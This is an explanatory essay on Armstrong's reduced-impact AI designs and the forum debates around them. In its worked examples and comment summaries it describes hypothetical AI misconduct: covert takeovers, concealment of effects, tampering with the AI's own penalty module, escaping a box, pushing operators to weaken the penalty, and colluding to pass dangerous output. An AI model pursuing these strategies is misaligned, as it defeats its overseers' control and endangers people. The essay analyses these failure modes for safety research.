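# Stuart Armstrong's "Domesticating reduced impact AIs": getting useful work from an AI built to change little

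## The idea of penalising an AI's impact, up to 2012

A reduced impact AI, or low impact AI, is a hypothetical artificial intelligence motivated partly to keep the world close to how it would have been without the AI. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, set out several ways of defining such a system in February 2012 on LessWrong, an online forum whose members often discuss AI safety. A year later, in *Domesticating reduced impact AIs* (2013), he described an imaginary design in more detail. This AI builds a paperclip and loses points if it makes the future differ from one in which it never acted. People build an AI to change something, so an AI that must change almost nothing may be no use to them.

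### Why a harmless goal can be dangerous

Suppose a company tells an AI to make paperclips. In the simplest model, the AI has a goal function (most authors call it a "utility function"), a rule that gives a number to each way the world could turn out, here the number of paperclips in it. To maximise this function, the AI calculates the average score of each available plan, weighting every possible outcome by its probability. It then carries out the plan with the highest average, and the procedure includes no condition for stopping.

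A weak AI with a production goal improves a factory. Armstrong and Levinstein (2015) point out in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* that the best plan for a very powerful one is to take over the Earth's resources for mass production and then start on the other planets. Similarly, an AI could filter spam by shutting down the internet, or get rid of a patient's cancer by killing her and destroying every cell in her body.

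Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at the same institute, gave the general reason this happens without malice. Matter, energy and computing power help with almost any goal, so a capable enough agent has reason to acquire them whatever its final goal. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, adds that acquiring them takes less effort as technology improves. Once an agent can build a space probe that copies itself, colonising much of the observable universe takes no more effort than making one successful probe.

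Capping the goal does not remove the problem. An AI whose goal is to make 32 paperclips gains nothing from a thirty-third, but Bostrom observes that it can still check that there are 32, all to specification, and then check again. Each round of tests adds less than the one before, but if testing carries no penalty and no other action scores higher, the AI keeps testing and gathering resources for more tests.

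Armstrong had also looked at satisficers, agents that settle for a plan once it is good enough. In *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011), he argued that a satisficer able to rewrite itself can easily reach its target by becoming a maximiser. A commenter gave the example of a game-show contestant whose target is an average of nine paperclips. She faces a coin toss. If she loses, she gets eight; if she wins, the host offers her nine, and then ten if she refuses the nine. A satisficer would accept the nine and average 8.5, missing the target, while a maximiser would hold out for ten and average nine. Another commenter objected that an agent with the cutoff written into its goal function has no reason to change. Armstrong replied that such an agent is already a maximiser with a bounded goal, which leads back to the 32 paperclips.

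### Why "change little" looked easier than "do no harm"

Adding prohibitions, the obvious fix, can go wrong. Danaher (2014), in *Bostrom on Superintelligence (6)*, gives the example of Isaac Asimov's fictional law that a robot may not injure a human or, through inaction, let one come to harm. A superintelligent robot might obey it by putting everybody into an artificial coma. Designers could forbid that too, but Armstrong and Levinstein expect the list of prohibitions to grow with the AI's power, from killing to imprisonment to loss of happiness or free will.

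Armstrong hoped to do without the list. Killing or imprisoning people on any scale is a large change, so an AI that changes little avoids it without needing a definition of death or freedom. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023), a review of the field, describes the same hope that low impact is a fairly easy objective to give an AI compared with the full range of human values. Armstrong called his approach strictly easier because designers would have to define physics and position but not human beings. He wanted it to provide time to correct errors and improve security, and perhaps a step towards an AI with good values, but he did not present it as a final answer to AI safety.

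He equates reduced impact with what Bostrom calls "domesticity". Bostrom's reasoning, as Danaher quotes it, is that it is hard to specify how a superintelligence should behave in general, but might be feasible to do so for one particular situation. Designers could therefore try to make it want to act only on a small scale and in a narrow context. The standard example is an oracle, an AI that only answers questions. One participant in an online reading group (*Superintelligence 14*, 2014) on Bostrom's book was surprised at this optimism, since Bostrom himself argues that even an AI with the goal of making ten paperclips could end up tiling the universe with computers. So a small goal is not enough to make an AI domestic, because the AI also needs a reason to leave everything else alone.

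### The score U − λR

Armstrong's reason is a penalty. The AI maximises a total score

U − λR

in which U is the goal function, R is a number that grows with the AI's expected effect on the world, and λ (lambda) is a weight that sets how heavily the penalty counts. Armstrong and Levinstein write μ for the weight.

U has to be bounded, meaning that it has a highest possible value. In Armstrong's 2012 example, the score rises with each paperclip up to a thousand and then stays flat. To illustrate with invented figures, let a thousand paperclips score 1 and set λ to 1. A modest plan that almost certainly yields the thousand might have U = 0.99 and R = 0.01, for a total of 0.98. Conquering the planet to make quite sure of them might have U = 0.999999 and R = 50, for a total of about −49. Doing nothing scores 0. The modest plan scores highest, and Bostrom's endless testing is no longer worthwhile,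 because a tiny gain in certainty cannot outweigh any noticeable impact. Without the bound, conquest could bring a U in the trillions, which would far outweigh a penalty of 50. The top score must also be easy to approach, or the modest plan will fall too far short of it.

R needs a baseline world to compare the AI's effects against. The world as it stood when the AI started is a poor choice because other people go on changing things, and Naiff and Goel note that an AI with this baseline gains by forcing everything back to its initial state. Armstrong instead chose the world in which the AI never got to act. To give that world a definite probability, he has the AI act if a chance event X occurs and not act otherwise (¬X). The AI can then compare what it expects given X with what it expects given ¬X.

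### Four intuitions about impact

The remaining difficulty is to say how different the two expected futures are. Armstrong's *The mathematics of reduced impact* (2012), subtitled "help needed", starts by comparing a superintelligent maximiser to the chess computer Deep Blue. Someone playing Deep Blue can predict few of its moves but knows that it will win. Similarly, the most important fact about a world containing a superintelligent maximiser is what the AI is maximising. Armstrong reasoned that the converse should hold for a reduced impact AI, so that knowing its motivation, or even that it exists, should do little to help an observer predict the future.

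The most direct measure is the sum, over all fully described possible worlds, of the gap between each world's probability given X and its probability given ¬X. This fails because a fully described world either contains the working AI or does not, so its probability is close to zero given either X or ¬X. The sum is therefore near its maximum of 2 whether the AI bends one piece of wire or dismantles the Earth. Leaving the AI itself out of the description does not help, since any disturbance spreads and eventually leaves atoms everywhere in slightly different places.

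Armstrong's first remedy is coarse-graining, which treats worlds that differ only in unimportant detail as the same world. The designers choose a huge number of measurements, such as the GDP of every country, the volume of sewage under every city, ticket prices for travelling circuses, and the pesticide that strawberry growers use. Worlds with very similar readings go into one group W, and the penalty depends on |P(W|X) − P(W|¬X)|, which is how much the AI changes the group's probability. The intuition is that similar worlds should be similarly likely whether or not the AI acts. No single measurement has to capture anything that people value, as long as the measurements are so numerous and varied that an AI could hardly take over the world without disturbing some of them.

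In the discussion under the post, Armstrong added that R should depend on the worst deviation on any measurement at any moment. If R averaged the deviations, an AI could seize the world, tidy up afterwards and receive only a small penalty. He compared averaging to a guard who reports that all the cameras show no intruder, except for camera 5, which is broken for some reason.

Armstrong conceded that an AI might in theory take over the cosmos without changing GDP, or tamper with whatever reports GDP to it. Commenters pressed the second point, noting that a program has access only to sensor readings, not to the things they measure, such as iron in the atmosphere. Armstrong also argued that he would not know where to begin looking for a loophole in a few million constraints. One commenter replied with the computer scientist C.A.R. Hoare's remark that a design can be so complicated that it has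 no obvious deficiencies, which does not mean it has none. The choice of measurements is a further problem. Naiff and Goel describe an AI whose actions slightly unbalance the Earth and so shift the planets' orbits over a billion years. Killing every human would displace a trivial amount of mass in comparison. To count the deaths as more important, the designers have to bring back some of the human values they had hoped to leave out.

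One could also compare only the overall shape of the AI's uncertainty, without matching up worlds. The intuition is that the future should be about as open with the AI as without it. Ordinarily the probabilities spread over many futures, but a powerful maximiser concentrates them on the few that suit its goal, which should change the variance or the number and height of the peaks. Armstrong suggested a related test, which measures how much one must add to a description of the future with the AI to describe the future without it. Both tests avoid the choice of measurements, but they ignore what the futures contain, so the variance can be the same whether or not there are people in them.

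Armstrong's third approach, "The information in the evidence", which he judged the most promising in 2013, measures how informative it is that the AI acted. This fact should matter less for prediction than the rest of what we know about the world. But it is hard to define how much a fact matters. The name of the next American president seems more important than the species of a plant in Armstrong's garden, but the two are equally important to anyone who tracks every particle, because within eight minutes the choice of plant has altered the positions of atoms in the sun. The president matters more only because real predictors work with averages such as temperature and pressure, so the measure relies on the AI being unable to track every particle.

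A second version of this approach looks at how the AI changes the importance of other facts. Ordinarily, who becomes the next president matters more than whether some complicated pattern of lights and sounds can take control of a human mind (an invented possibility). If a superintelligence is about to seize power, the second matters more. Armstrong's intuition is that facts should keep their relative importance whether or not the AI acts. To take over the world under this penalty, an AI would have to exploit only facts that were going to matter anyway, and to just the right degree. He thought this idea could be very powerful, but he hadn't worked out a formula for it.

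### The sneeze and the hurricane

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong, thought the whole approach was mistaken. In a comment on the 2012 post, he wrote that an AI with a huge penalty for moving the world off its expected path would deploy nanotechnology on a massive scale to cancel its side effects and force the world back. In his example, someone asks an oracle whether a computer program halts, and it answers yes. Seeing the answer makes the person sneeze, which changes the weather and prevents a hurricane that would have destroyed Florida. The oracle realises this, breaks out of its box and destroys Florida in the manner most like a hurricane.

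The story is a joke, but it shows a real problem with R, which rewards an AI for leaving little net difference rather than for doing little. Naiff and Goel describe nearly the same fault under the name "offsetting problem". Once an AI has had a large effect, a baseline in which it never acted gives it reason to reverse that effect, even if the reversal does harm.

Paul Christiano, whom Armstrong thanks at the start of the post, replied that the AI can always do nothing. If U lies between 0 and 1 and doing nothing carries no penalty, a plan with a weighted penalty above 1 can never be the best option. This limits the impact the AI will accept, which answers Yudkowsky as long as massive nanotechnology reliably registers as an impact. A plan that hides its traces well enough to get a low R would still fall within the limit. Armstrong's rule about the worst deviation at any moment is meant to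 catch such plans.

Yudkowsky doubted that anything the AI did could have a small effect, since the effects of even a different pattern of firing transistors spread outward, as a sneeze's do. Christiano answered that R compares the AI's probabilities, which chaos leaves almost unchanged. If a hurricane forms when an odd number of a million small events occur, changing any one event flips the outcome. But if one of the other events is a fair coin toss, the chance of a hurricane is 50 per cent with or without the change. The change barely affects the probability even if the AI knows the other events very well. If it has an independent 1 per cent chance of being wrong about each of just a thousand of them, changing one event moves the hurricane's probability by about two parts in a billion. Christiano's reply therefore seems sound for effects that the AI cannot foresee, because an AI that gives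 a hurricane in Florida the same probability either way has no effect to correct.

A commenter called wedrifid then gave a version of the example that did not depend on chaos. Suppose the answer to the question about the program amounts to a proof of a theorem. The theorem leads to new applied physics and then to a new energy technology, and the oracle knows enough about people and economies to see that every likely result lies far from the baseline. Refusing to answer might be even worse, because silence would reveal how much the answer matters. Yudkowsky congratulated him, because one predictable large effect is enough. The example shows that Christiano's argument about probabilities covers only accidental effects, because a correct answer to an important question has large effects for reasons that a clever AI can follow.

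Christiano fell back on a narrower arrangement, in which R covers only the world outside a sealed box for the next hour and the operators burn the AI before reading its answer. Yudkowsky asked whether the impact measure still contributed anything, or whether the safety came from the short horizon, the short message and burning the AI. Christiano conceded that the arrangement was only a formal way of saying "stay in the box". He doubted that Armstrong would find a notion of minimal impact that lets an AI perform tasks.

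Armstrong had asked readers to set aside the social consequences of a successful first test, but he accepted that the AI would not act if it could foresee them. If the company behind it were about to sell shares and publish the test results, the AI could predict a movement in the Dow Jones index. Any output would then carry a large penalty, so the AI would output nothing. To get work out of it, he wanted measurements chaotic enough to hide the effects of a small success but predictable enough to reveal an AI takeover, such as the volatility of the index rather than its level. He called this "a tall order" and worried most that there might not be enough such measurements to cover all the ways an AI could misbehave.

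## The February 2013 design and the problem of usefulness

A year after asking for help with the mathematics, Armstrong tried to construct one case in which the penalty would clearly work. Nobody could carry out the experiment he described in *Domesticating reduced impact AIs*, but he told readers not to worry about that yet, because he first wanted to know whether the logic was sound.

### The box and the two AIs

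The experiment takes place in a box with enough machinery for an AI to make a paperclip or to begin taking over the universe. An antimatter bomb inside the box explodes after one hour and destroys everything in it. A large cloud of antimatter gas surrounds the box and moves chaotically.

Armstrong assumes that the AI could easily get out and spread across the universe, and he counts the design as a success only if the AI does not want to. The gas is there to erase small traces, not to hold the AI in. Whether the box contained a paperclip slightly affects how the debris flies out, and countless collisions in the gas then scramble that difference until nobody can use it to predict anything.

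Two AIs share the box. The "master" runs from the start and has the motivation that Armstrong wants to constrain. It can only write the source code of a "disciple", which is off. After 30 minutes, a random process X produces 1 or 0 with equal probability. If X = 1, the code goes into the disciple, which starts up unless the master has left the code empty. If X = 0 (the ¬X of the earlier design), nothing happens. The bomb goes off half an hour later either way.

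This arrangement gives the master a baseline it can reason about. A running AI knows that it is running, and Armstrong thought it was "asking for trouble" to make it imagine that nobody had switched it on. The master writes its code before X happens, when X could still go either way. A commenter, Manfred, preferred a single AI that compares the real world with a model in which a resistor replaces the AI. Armstrong replied that specifying how the past could have gone differently seemed harder than specifying two outcomes of a future chance event.

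The inside of the box will obviously differ between the two cases, so R covers only a region of space and time called F. In the simplest version, F is everything from two hours after the start, which is an hour after the explosion. It could also be the whole universe except the box and the cloud during the experiment. For any possible world w, w<sub>F</sub> is the part of w that lies in F. Two worlds with different events in the box can therefore have the same w<sub>F</sub>. The penalty for each world is

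R(w) = |P(w<sub>F</sub>|X=1) − P(w<sub>F</sub>|X=0)|

and R is the sum of these over all worlds, with "some reasonable weights" that Armstrong does not specify.

The formula closely resembles the direct comparison from 2012, which failed because every fully described world either contains the working AI or does not. In the 2013 design, by the time F begins, the bomb has destroyed any disciple that stayed in the box. The designers also do not need a list of measurements, since the master cannot follow the gas and therefore treats the worlds it cannot tell apart as one group.

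### What the design takes for granted

The design depends on the assumption that the master cannot "unravel chaos", that is, solve chaotic equations accurately enough to get numerical answers. A master that could follow every collision would know which later worlds would follow if there were a paperclip and which would follow if there were not. R would then be high even for the most discreet disciple.

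Armstrong also assumes that the master finds X truly random, affects the world only through the code, and understands physics well enough to know what F refers to. Nobody watches the experiment. The AI may know every detail of the setup, because Armstrong does not rely on secrecy.

Another assumption is that the master cannot directly change its goal function, its penalty or the module that estimates probabilities. A commenter explained that the master could otherwise make the module give every event a probability of zero, which would bring R to zero, and then optimise the universe. The commenter suggested writing the original module into the definition of the score, so that the master would gain nothing by tampering with the working copy. Armstrong mentions a similar option in his post. Armstrong and Levinstein still list the problem as unresolved, and warn against defining the module as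 the output of "that box over there", because an AI can physically alter a box.

### A worked example

Armstrong sets U at 1 if the disciple builds at least one paperclip and 0 otherwise. He expects the master to choose between a disciple that does nothing, one that builds a paperclip or two, and one that optimises the universe. The post gives no figures, so those below are invented.

Suppose there are only three coarse futures: one party wins the next election, the other party wins, or an AI controls the planet. If X = 0, their probabilities are 0.70, 0.30 and 0. A disciple that builds a paperclip unseen changes them to 0.69, 0.31 and 0, because the master can still foresee some tiny effect. R is then 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02. A takeover changes them to 0, 0 and 1, so R is 0.70 + 0.30 + 1 = 2, the maximum.

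The paperclip plan succeeds with probability 0.99 and the takeover with probability 0.9999. The takeover's probability is slightly higher because, as Armstrong told a commenter, a second paperclip makes it more certain that at least one exists and that the AI has not merely imagined it.

| Disciple's plan | U | R | Score at λ = 0.001 | Score at λ = 1 | Score at λ = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
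| Build a paperclip unseen | 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.98998 | 0.97 | −0.21 |
| Take over | 0.9999 | 2 | 0.9979 | −1.0001 | −119.0001 |

At λ = 0.001, the penalty is too weak to stop the master from writing a disciple that takes over. At λ = 60, it is so strong that the master won't choose even the paperclip. The master chooses the paperclip for any λ between 0.005 and 49.5, a comfortably wide range.

Armstrong saw "a great security feature" in this design. If the AI is smarter than its designers expected, it foresees more of the paperclip's effects, so R rises and doing nothing becomes more attractive. At λ = 10, for instance, the paperclip plan scores 0.79. If better prediction raises its R from 0.02 to 0.12, its score falls to −0.21 and the master leaves the code empty. This is reassuring as long as the extra intelligence doesn't help the AI find harmful plans with a low R.

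Manfred pointed out that a measure based on the overlap between two probability distributions can be low even when the AI has a small chance of causing something enormous. A harmful plan of this kind needs no special cleverness. In the example, a careless disciple that leads to a takeover with probability 0.005, and otherwise leaves the election odds alone, has an R of only 0.01, half that of the harmless paperclip. If it is equally likely to produce a paperclip, the master prefers it at every λ. Armstrong's reply did not address this point. His unspecified weights could make the takeover count for more, but then the designers would have to say which futures are bad, which they had hoped to avoid. Manfred grew more pessimistic as he thought about the problem. He put the chance of finding a workable definition of "different" that was simpler than a model of what a human wants at somewhat over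 20 per cent.

### A paperclip that nobody may see

In this design, the bomb destroys the paperclip and nobody ever learns whether it existed. Armstrong added a note to the post to make this clear, and wrote that getting useful work out of the AI would be "the next step, if this model holds up". The design therefore does not solve the problem of usefulness, since at best it describes an AI that safely does something of no value to anyone.

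The same numbers show how hard the next step is. Suppose the operators keep the paperclip and newspapers report that a superintelligent AI made it. Those reports appear in every later future but in none of the baseline futures. The two parties may still have chances of exactly 0.70 and 0.30, but the two old futures now have zero probability, and two new ones have replaced them. R is therefore 0.70 + 0.30 + 0.70 + 0.30 = 2, the same as if the AI had conquered the planet.

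With U = 0.99, the useful plan scores 0.99 − 2λ and the takeover scores 0.9999 − 2λ. The takeover scores 0.0099 higher whatever λ is, so no value of λ makes the master choose the useful plan. It chooses the takeover when λ is below about 0.5 and does nothing when λ is above that.

The designers could declare newspaper reports unimportant and group the futures accordingly, but news of a working superintelligence may well be important. Any useful product will also have some effects that people care about, or they would not want it.

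### The discussion under the post

A commenter called CCC raised the first objection, that information about whether the AI had built the paperclip might survive the explosion. A success would encourage more AI research, which is itself an impact. CCC expected the disciple to prevent this by destroying or subverting any sensors in the cloud, or by waiting until a few seconds before the explosion and then rushing to make one paperclip. CCC considered this a fairly innocuous way for an AI to fail. Armstrong answered that in his example nobody observes the AI and anyone is unlikely to detect the paperclip. CCC accepted this, but said it raised the question of how to get anything useful out of the system.

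Vladimir Nesov turned the point into a general argument. People build an AI because they need what it makes, so they expect its work to influence the future. Useful work therefore implies a large R, while refusing to work gives an R of zero, so the AI will refuse. Or it might do better still by making the paperclip and then taking over the universe so carefully that nobody ever finds out about either. A stronger penalty makes this cover-up less likely, but makes it equally hard to produce the paperclip at an acceptable R. A weaker penalty may allow both the paperclip and the cover-up.

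Armstrong replied that a hidden takeover has just as high an R as an open one. R uses the AI's own probabilities, so it makes no difference whether humans could detect the takeover. An AI that plans a secret takeover expects a different future than it otherwise would, because it could not plan the takeover if it could not tell the two futures apart.

Nesov doubted this because he thought a hidden takeover would leave the world more like the undisturbed one than an open takeover would, and that a sensible R should reflect the resemblance. He also objected that "the AI takes over discreetly" describes a huge set of possible worlds, and that the AI could not predict which of them would come about. Armstrong said he needed only the two kinds of takeover to be about equally likely to succeed. Another commenter, Elithrion, added that even if the hidden takeover had a somewhat lower R, its R would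 still be vastly higher than that of an unseen paperclip.

For an unweighted sum, Armstrong seems to be right. A lasting cover-up needs something to maintain it, and whatever maintains it is in F, so the futures that contain it had almost no probability before. R therefore comes to nearly 2 for both kinds of takeover. But he is right only because R depends on how the probabilities of futures change and not on how different those futures are. For the same reason, a single newspaper report can produce as high an R as a conquest. Elithrion thought it would be difficult to argue that making a paperclip was equivalent to an open takeover, even with some of the assumptions relaxed, but under this formula relaxing the assumption that nobody sees the paperclip is enough to make them equivalent.

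Others were blunter about the design's usefulness. One commenter observed that the antimatter would destroy any change small enough for it to hide before anyone could use it. Another joked that the AI would spend its last minute etching the solutions to all of humanity's problems into the paperclip, and the experimenters would then congratulate themselves on their escape. Strange7 called the model "inherently a dead end for any useful applications" and predicted that a smart enough AI would put its affairs in order and then destroy itself in a way that left nothing interesting to analyse. Armstrong considered that a plus, and suggested using utility indifference or something like it to get some useful information out.

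### Utility indifference

Armstrong had described this idea earlier, in *Utility indifference* (2010). He imagines a guard with a finger on a detonator, ready to blow up an AI at the first sign of betrayal. A clever AI would deal with the guard before betraying anyone, but it would have no reason to do so if it valued being blown up exactly as much as betraying people successfully.

The method is to choose a chance event and adjust the AI's utility function. Suppose all the worlds that share the same history up to the event have an average utility of 0.2 if it happens and 0.9 if it does not. Adding 0.7 to the utility of every world in which it happens makes both averages 0.9, so the AI gains nothing by making the event more or less likely. Armstrong proved that, until the event takes place, such an agent makes the same decisions whatever the event's probability.

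This might help if a quantum measurement decided whether the operators get to see the paperclip, and the AI were made indifferent to the result. The AI would then choose its actions as if the bomb were certain to destroy the paperclip, even when the operators were almost sure to see it. Armstrong did not work out such a scheme in the discussion. His method adjusts a utility function, and U − λR is not strictly one, because R contains the AI's own probability estimates. The larger difficulty is that the AI would ignore any harm that came from the operators seeing the paperclip, since it would ignore all the consequences of their seeing it.

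Strange7 asked what would stop an indifferent AI from manipulating the outcome for the sake of its other goals. Armstrong answered that the AI cannot value any change to that outcome. This only partly answers the question, because although the AI has no reason to interfere for the outcome's own sake, it also has no reason to protect the outcome if interfering helps with another goal.

### Physics that nobody knows about

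A commenter called Shmi looked for gaps between what U rewards and what R covers. F leaves out part of spacetime, so the AI might create a copy of the universe outside F and turn the copy into paperclips. Armstrong added a clause to the post saying that the AI obeys the laws of physics as people understand them. Shmi replied that people's understanding may be wrong, and that the AI might build a wormhole or a faster-than-light drive. Armstrong conceded that the approach fails if the AI can do this, but thought the same holds for any AI whose safety depends on definitions it can break. Another commenter, Larks, objected to the comparison because hardly anyone believes basic arithmetic will turn out to be inconsistent, whereas it seems very likely that current physics is wrong somewhere.

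Yudkowsky disagreed that all designs share the weakness. He would not start hurting people if he discovered that he could violate the laws of physics, and he saw no reason why an AI with good values would. He argued that the important question is whether the AI is searching for flaws in its constraints. Armstrong worried that a designed goal, which rests on a formal description of the world, might come to mean something else if that description turned out to be false. CCC gave the example of an AI that has only seen metal and so has learned to define a paperclip by its shape. It escapes, finds a lake, and discovers that ice can hold the shape but melts in heat, so it puts out the sun to keep its ice paperclips frozen.

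Yudkowsky's distinction counts against the 2013 design. Its master looks for the plan with the highest U − λR and does not aim to leave the world alone for the world's sake. Such a search would turn up plans whose effects fall outside F. Because U has an upper limit, the AI gains very little from this loophole, but a maximiser will accept even a very small gain if it loses nothing by doing so.

### Turning down the weight

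The post assumes that somebody has chosen a penalty weight at which the AI will "just about be able to do something". Armstrong notes that an AI might influence people to set the penalty too low, for instance by deliberately doing nothing until they lose patience.

The obvious procedure is to start with a weight so high that the AI does nothing, then lower it until the AI does some work. Armstrong and Levinstein consider this unsafe because nobody knows roughly where the right value lies, or therefore how large the steps should be. The operators might take a million steps while the AI does nothing, then skip the safe range with the next step and land in the dangerous one.

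This can happen with the invented figures. Suppose a useful plan has U = 0.99 and R = 1.98, just short of the maximum. The AI prefers it both to a takeover and to doing nothing only if λ lies between 0.495 and 0.5. Operators who start at 60 and halve the weight each time see no action at 60, 30, 15, 7.5, 3.75, 1.875 or 0.9375. At the next value, about 0.469, the AI takes over. Smaller steps would have landed in the range, but the operators cannot tell from the seven failures that they need them. If the useful plan's R rises to 1.981, no value of λ makes the AI prefer that plan to both alternatives.

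Armstrong and Levinstein regard this last case as the central failure. If the AI can predict what will follow from the news that it did anything at all, there may be no safe weight, and the AI must either do nothing or have a large impact. Armstrong had already come close to this conclusion in November 2013, nine months after the February post. In *Reduced impact AI*, which uses a different penalty, he wrote that most values of λ give either an ordinary maximiser or "a complicated way of doing nothing", and that what happens in between is unclear.

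Naiff and Goel add that even operators who reach a safe range may not stay in it, because the range may be unstable. The operators may also fail to notice that they have left it. The AI may foresee long-term effects that people do not, so it may knowingly take a drastic action that looks safe to everyone watching. Naiff and Goel conclude that using the penalty satisfactorily remains an open problem even with the correct formula for impact.

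Armstrong and Levinstein therefore suggest exempting the desired effect from the penalty instead of looking for a better weight. People can often describe the one effect they want quite precisely, even though they cannot list in advance all the effects they want to prevent. The designers could, for example, exempt the influence the AI has on the future through a single output wire.

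## Ways of letting useful output through, November 2013 to 2017

Armstrong described the exempt output wire in *Reduced impact AI* in November 2013. Over the next two years he added other ways of getting useful work out of a low impact AI. He and Levinstein finalized them in their paper, which is dated 2015 on its title page but came out in 2017.

### The output channel

In Armstrong's example, a comet is heading for Earth. Governments have built a giant laser on the moon that could vaporise the comet, but they don't have enough data to aim it, so they ask a superintelligent AI for the coordinates. The AI can move about freely, and its goal function U rewards saving humans. Armstrong wants the AI to supply the coordinates, turn itself off and do nothing else.

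Armstrong begins with a new test of impact. If a very thorough search of the solar system 50 years from now finds no evidence that a man ever existed, he had little impact. To apply this test to an AI, Armstrong defines a thin slice of the future, 50 years from now, and lets S stand for the positions and velocities of all the particles in it. Nothing can reach a date 60 years away without crossing the slice, so any lasting effect must pass through S. Armstrong assumes classical physics, in which a perfect reasoner with perfect data could work out the whole past, so he blurs the data in S slightly.

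The searcher is imaginary. The AI's probability module comes in a limited version P′, which it actually runs, and an ideal version P with almost unlimited time and memory. P′ cannot calculate what P would conclude from S, but it can make an estimate, much as a novice can predict that a grandmaster will win without being able to find the moves. The penalty is the AI's estimate of the ratio

P(S|X,B) / P(S|¬X,B)

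X is again the event that starts the AI, here a signal getting through a wire, and B is everything known about the world beforehand. If the ratio is close to 1, the data don't show whether the AI ever ran. The AI works in a closed room. After an hour, the operators erase its memory and shake the room, which gives the AI a chance to leave no trace.

With this penalty alone, the AI would not aim the laser, because its answer decides whether the Earth stays habitable. Armstrong therefore puts the output message, O, into both halves of the ratio:

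P(S|X,O,B) / P(S|¬X,Õ,B)

The numerator is the probability of the data if the AI ran and sent the message, and the denominator is their probability if the AI never ran but the same message came out anyway. To make the second case possible, the wire connects to a container of gas whenever the AI fails to start, and random changes in pressure produce a message. This message will almost never contain the right coordinates, but there must be some chance that it does, because a probability conditional on an impossible event is undefined.

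The researcher Daniel Dewey noticed a problem with this. Anyone who saw perfect coordinates and knew that the starting signal had failed would conclude that the AI had started some other way, perhaps because of a cosmic ray. Armstrong therefore wrote Õ in the lower half, which means that the message came from the gas alone.

If the AI sends the coordinates and turns itself off, the laser destroys the comet in both worlds, and newspapers thank the AI even in the world where it never ran. Fifty years later the two worlds look alike, so the ratio is about 1. The newspaper reports that made useful work impossible in the February 2013 design therefore no longer count against the AI. If the AI also takes over the solar system, and the traces of this are certain in the numerator but have a probability of one in a billion in the denominator, the ratio is a billion.

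Armstrong and Levinstein add the message to their other impact measures in the same way. With coarse-graining, R becomes the largest difference between P(V|X,O) and P(V|¬X,O) over all sets of readings V. They also replace the 50-year ratio with the share of the slice's data that must be randomly sampled before P's odds on whether the AI had run reach 10 to 1. As printed, this R is larger for an AI that is harder to detect, so it would have to be inverted to serve as a penalty.

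The sampling idea came out of a conversation with Yudkowsky. In *Reduced impact in practice*, Armstrong (2014) compares a paperclip-making AI with a program that only calculates the digits of e. He requires that a superintelligence sampling the world 50 years later need as much data to reach 90-to-1 odds on whether the AI ran as on whether the program ran. The AI could meet this requirement by conquering the universe and writing all over it whether the program ran, so he suggested counting only evidence about the program that is not also evidence about the AI.

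### What the channel leaves unsafe

Armstrong did not think he had made the message safe. The AI incurs no penalty for gaining power through what it says over the output channel, and he told commenters that this channel was "the only unsafe part of the system". The operators have to limit the danger in other ways, for instance by accepting only coordinates. Even coordinates might be harmful. A commenter suggested that the AI could shrink the comet and steer the rest into a particular city. Armstrong replied that an AI whose goal was to save humans would gain nothing by this.

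Another commenter asked what advantage the scheme had over an ordinary sealed box with one wire. Armstrong conceded that for the moment there was little difference, though he thought it useful that his restriction was "epistemic" rather than physical, since it limits the evidence the AI leaves behind, not where the AI can go. A commenter added that a smarter AI is better at keeping its impact low, but also better at getting out of a box. Someone else compared this to having the AI design its own box, and objected that it could still escape through the output channel, by way of the person reading its messages. Armstrong also gave an example of a small amount of useful work that needs no exempt channel. If a constant stream of paperclips passes through the room and nobody keeps careful count, the AI can add a few, and nobody could detect them 50 years later.

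Another commenter worried that the AI might act without restraint for 49 years and spend the last year restoring everything. Armstrong answered that it would have to recreate the missing art, the buildings and whole human societies with false memories, and catch the light that had already left the solar system. He was willing to make the slice thicker and the data from distant space more precise, which would make the cover-up even harder. The commenter replied that the AI might use its one permitted output to break the comet into a dust cloud that hid the Earth from the rest of the universe.

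The noisy gas causes a stranger problem. A message of 100 bytes has 800 bits, so the chance that random noise produces it is 1 in 2<sup>800</sup>, or about 1 in 10<sup>241</sup>. Õ specifies that the gas typed the message, but a commenter pointed out that something might have controlled the gas. Perhaps aliens did it as a prank, or perhaps the AI is in a simulation. Both explanations are very improbable, but far more likely than 1 in 10<sup>241</sup>. The AI may therefore compare its effects with a bizarre baseline. For example, if it concludes that only its immediate surroundings exist, it may ignore the destruction of everything else.

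The commenter suggested keeping messages very short, if necessary by dividing a question into many questions with one-bit answers. Noise would produce two given 20-bit coordinates (an invented example) with a probability of about 1 in a trillion, which makes aliens a much less plausible alternative explanation than they would be for a long message. So the objection is weaker for the laser than for a long report or a blueprint. Another commenter, though, expected that separate AIs could collude to assemble the same dangerous message from their pieces, so splitting up a long answer may not help.

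### Allowing for good advice

Armstrong next looked for a way to restrict what the message contains. In *The AI, the best human advisor* (2015), he puts a whole brain emulation, a computer copy of a human mind, in the box with the AI. The emulation sends advice if the AI does not start, so a sensible message no longer proves that the AI was on. With this setup alone, though, the AI would imitate the emulation exactly, and its advice would be no better than a person's.

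Suppose the owners want to make ten million dollars in a year. Given the equivalent of three weeks to think, the emulation has a 0.1 per cent chance of advising them well enough, while the AI would almost certainly succeed. Armstrong exempts only this success from the penalty. The AI must make the world resemble one in which the emulation's advice happened to succeed. A lucky human adviser would not send hidden instructions for building self-replicating machines, so an AI that sent them would incur a large penalty.

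He soon decided that he did not need the emulation. Armstrong (2015), in *Chatbots or set answers, not WBEs*, replaces it with a chatbot or, for some questions, a random choice from a fixed list. The final version in the paper uses a list of a thousand stocks. The AI recommends one of them, and if the AI is off, a random device does. If the recommended stock then does better than all the others, the operators announce that the AI's advice was good. With A standing for this announcement, the penalty is

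R = max |P(V|X,A) − P(V|¬X,A)|

again taken over all sets of readings V. Without the AI, A has a probability of exactly 1 in 1,000. If the AI picks the best stock 90 per cent of the time (an invented figure), A is 900 times as likely with the AI as without it. An observer who hears the announcement therefore has strong evidence that the AI was on, and conditioning on A removes that evidence from the penalty. Armstrong and Levinstein call the AI a "probability pump" because it makes a success that could have happened anyway much more likely.

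They condition on the announcement rather than the wealth itself because an announcement is easier to define. Making the announcement the AI's goal would be dangerous, since the AI could threaten or deceive the operators to get it. But here the announcement, A, only selects the worlds that serve as a baseline. In those worlds there is no AI, and the operators announce success because the stock really did well. An AI that forced the announcement would make the world differ from that baseline and lose points.

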